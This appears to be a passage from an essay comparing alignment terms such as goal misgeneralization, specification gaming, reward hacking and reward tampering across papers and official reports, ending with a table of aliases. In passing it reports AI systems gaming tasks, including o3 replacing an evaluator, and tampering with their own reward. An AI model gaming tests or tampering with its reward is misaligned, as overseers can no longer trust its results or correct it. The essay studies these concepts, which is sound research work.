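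Part of the argument between Wentworth and Hubinger was purely verbal, as Wentworth acknowledged when he added that the names had misled him. Byrnes reported using four terms for years before noticing that they formed two pairs of near-synonyms. But people also learned from the same posts that nobody can classify the pull-request system without deciding what reward a forced merge would have received. That question is about reward functions, and it would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Nobody has tried to estimate how much of the discussion was about terms and how much was about substance.

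### What a new name can do

The case for a new name is that it can group examples people had treated as unrelated and reach readers whom the old name put off. Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples combined several older lists under one description. The best evidence that a new name can reach such readers is the spread of "goal misgeneralization" after 2022.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) cites both of the 2022 papers and a 2024 paper on using feedback from language models to counteract goal misgeneralization. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who write technical standards, lists goal misgeneralization as a source of risk and explains it with a version of Shah and colleagues' restaurant example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write, has a glossary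 entry for "goal misgeneralisation" but none for inner or outer alignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy for what they also call goal misgeneralization, and Brown and Young measured how agents generalize.

This shows that the name spread, but not that it spread because it was better. The coin experiment is easy to remember, one of the papers came from DeepMind and the other appeared at a major conference, all of which could also explain the spread. "Objective robustness failure" had been attached to the same experiment for only about a year, so the two names can't be compared fairly. Ngo's complaint that the translation confused people could still be right, because a term can be cited often even when its users understand it differently.

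New names also keep appearing before there is evidence for them. *Semantic Reward Collapse* uses its title phrase for what happens when training compresses different kinds of dissatisfaction into one penalty, so that the system gets no information about why an answer scored badly. For example, "this is false" and "this is rude" might produce the same penalty. The paper distinguishes this from specification gaming, which is a gap between the stated objective and the intended one. The fix may also differ, because designers might have to keep the categories of reward separate during training rather than refine the objective. A different fix is a good reason for a separate name, but the paper makes the proposal conditional on empirical confirmation, so for now the name refers to a hypothesis.

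### Definitions in official documents

After several years, surveys and official reports mostly agree on "goal misgeneralization" for a wrong goal learned from correct feedback, but they don't agree on a term for failures caused by incorrect feedback. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, sorts most failures into reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, and adds in a footnote that reward hacking is broadly a kind of specification gaming. DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety uses "specification gaming" for all failures caused by incorrect feedback.

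| Document | Name for failures from a faulty objective | Where reward tampering goes |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment* | Reward hacking | A special case of reward hacking |
| *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* | Specification gaming | Something that specification gaming can lead to |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Goal misspecification | A kind of goal misgeneralization |
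| DeepMind's 2025 approach | Specification gaming | An example in which both causes can combine |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Goal misspecification | No entry in the glossary |

Reward tampering falls on opposite sides of the main division in the first and third rows. This is more serious than a difference in labels, because the two sides suggest different fixes.

Definitions can also vary within one document. The 2026 report's glossary describes goal misspecification as a gap between the specified objective and the developer's intended goal, but a box in the main text refers to a goal given "by a developer or user". A customer who writes a careless prompt has therefore misspecified a goal under the box's wording but not under the glossary's. The report does not discuss this difference, which is the distinction between exploiting a training reward and gaming a task.

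The same report describes goal misgeneralization in three ways. In the box, a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. In the glossary, it learns a goal that fits the data but "generalises incorrectly to new data". Only a later passage on remedies mentions that the agent keeps its capabilities while pursuing an unintended goal. Without this condition, an agent that gets stuck behind a crate in a new level could qualify. Shah and colleagues had included "competently pursues an undesired goal" in their definition to exclude such cases. The standards catalogue keeps the condition by contrasting goal misgeneralization with "capability misgeneralization", in which a system performs badly in general. It is less clear about how goal misgeneralization relates to the older term "robustness failure". It calls goal misgeneralization a type of robustness failure, then says the restaurant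 chatbot is not showing a standard robustness failure.

The 2026 report's glossary has no entry for "reward hacking", but the report defines the term in passing as finding "unintended shortcuts that score well on training or evaluation objectives". By including evaluation objectives, the definition follows the newer usage, in which a fully trained model can reward hack a test that was not part of its training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also fits that usage. By contrast, Ngo's 2022 paper reserved the term for exploiting a misspecified reward.

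The glossary also defines "tampering" as secretly interfering with a system's development, for instance by inserting hidden code. In the alignment literature, the word usually refers to an AI system interfering with its own reward. A newcomer who looked it up in the glossary would misunderstand who does the tampering. The report handles "systemic risks" much better, because that entry notes that the European Union's AI Act defines the phrase differently and quotes the other definition. Similar notes under "tampering" and a new entry for "reward hacking" would help readers more than a ruling on which usage is correct.

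### Would formal definitions settle it?

Defining terms mathematically removes some ambiguities but exposes others. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not "low reward", although their definition of goal misgeneralization needs both. Shah and colleagues did not set a general reference value either, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes an exception for two of their examples.

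In the altered levels, for example, Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent got the coin only slightly more often than a policy of moving or jumping right. Its reward is low compared with that of an agent that always fetches the coin, but slightly high compared with that of the simple policy. Someone has to choose the comparison before the formula can classify the agent. For reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues chose their base policy as the comparison, and their classifications depend on that choice.

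Formal definitions have still been useful, though more for proving things about a concept than for getting people to use a word in one way. Skalse and colleagues' definition made it possible to prove that a useful proxy is almost always hackable, and it gave Laidlaw and colleagues something precise to object to.

In education research, *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* describes choosing a winner among existing terms as the traditional approach to overlapping constructs, and says that it rarely produces a definitive solution because each construct usually has some evidence in its favour. In their later article, Wulff and Mata distinguish designing better concepts, which they consider fairly tractable, from the harder social project of getting people to adopt them.

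Alignment researchers have successfully replaced a few terms. "Mesa-optimizer" displaced "daemon", and Langosco and colleagues agreed to replace their own term, "objective robustness failure", with Shah's "goal misgeneralization". Few people had used either of the old terms in print. But AI companies and evaluators use "reward hacking", and the term also appears in government reports, so restricting it to its meaning in the 2016 paper would require agreement from people who have never read that paper.

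### Describing the failure instead

Shah's advice doesn't require researchers to agree on terms. He would describe the quality of the feedback and the distribution of the training data instead of calling a failure inner or outer. For the coin agent, a researcher would write that every reward was correct and that every training level had the coin at the far end. For InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, a researcher would write that the training probably included few harmful requests and that the raters were told to put helpfulness first. Each description identifies something developers can check, and the InstructGPT description doesn't require first settling a question that Shah and colleagues had to leave open.

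*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly organizes its chapter on developing trustworthy systems. Its sections follow the engineering process from specification and validation, through design and implementation, to verification. These top-level divisions don't require agreement on kinds of failure, but they also don't determine where a particular failure belongs.

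Descriptions also have limits, because they still depend on what "good feedback" means and outsiders often lack the information to write them. METR could see that o3 had replaced an evaluator, but had no access to the rewards that might have taught it to. A name based on behaviour, such as "task gaming", is useful because it doesn't require that knowledge. A paper that only described a failure would also be harder to find than one that named it, because readers can't search for wording they haven't seen.

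Combining Shah's advice with Furnas and colleagues' aliases is probably the most practical approach. A writer would describe the feedback and the data in the text, choose one name, and list the others once so that people searching for them can find the text. LessWrong's wiki already lists earlier names for mesa-optimizers, but it doesn't mention where their meanings differ, which a list of aliases should do. The table below lists aliases for the main terms and notes where their meanings differ. The last column gives the nearest older term, which is seldom an exact synonym.

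| Term | What must be true for it to apply | Nearest older term |
|---|---|---|
| Outer misalignment | The training objective differs from what the designers want, whether or not the system exploits the difference | Wiener's wrong "purpose put into the machine" |
| Inner misalignment, strict sense | The system searches for actions that score well on an internal objective, and that objective differs from the training objective | Optimization daemon, if misaligned |
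| Goal misgeneralization | The training feedback was correct, and the system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations | Objective robustness failure; for classifiers, shortcut learning |
| Specification gaming | The behaviour satisfies the letter of a stated objective and defeats its purpose | Perverse instantiation |
| Reward hacking, older sense | The system earns high training reward by unintended behaviour | Wireheading, the word's first and narrower meaning |
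| Reward hacking, recent usage | The system cheats on a task or test, whether or not anyone trained it on the score | Reward hacking, older sense |
| Misspecified-reward exploitation | Training reinforced the behaviour because the reward function wrongly scored it highly | Reward hacking, older sense |
| Task gaming | The system cheats on a task given in the prompt, whatever in training caused it | Specification gaming |
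| Reward tampering | The system interferes with the process that produces its reward | Wireheading |
| Overoptimization | Further optimization of a proxy lowers the true objective | Goodhart's law |
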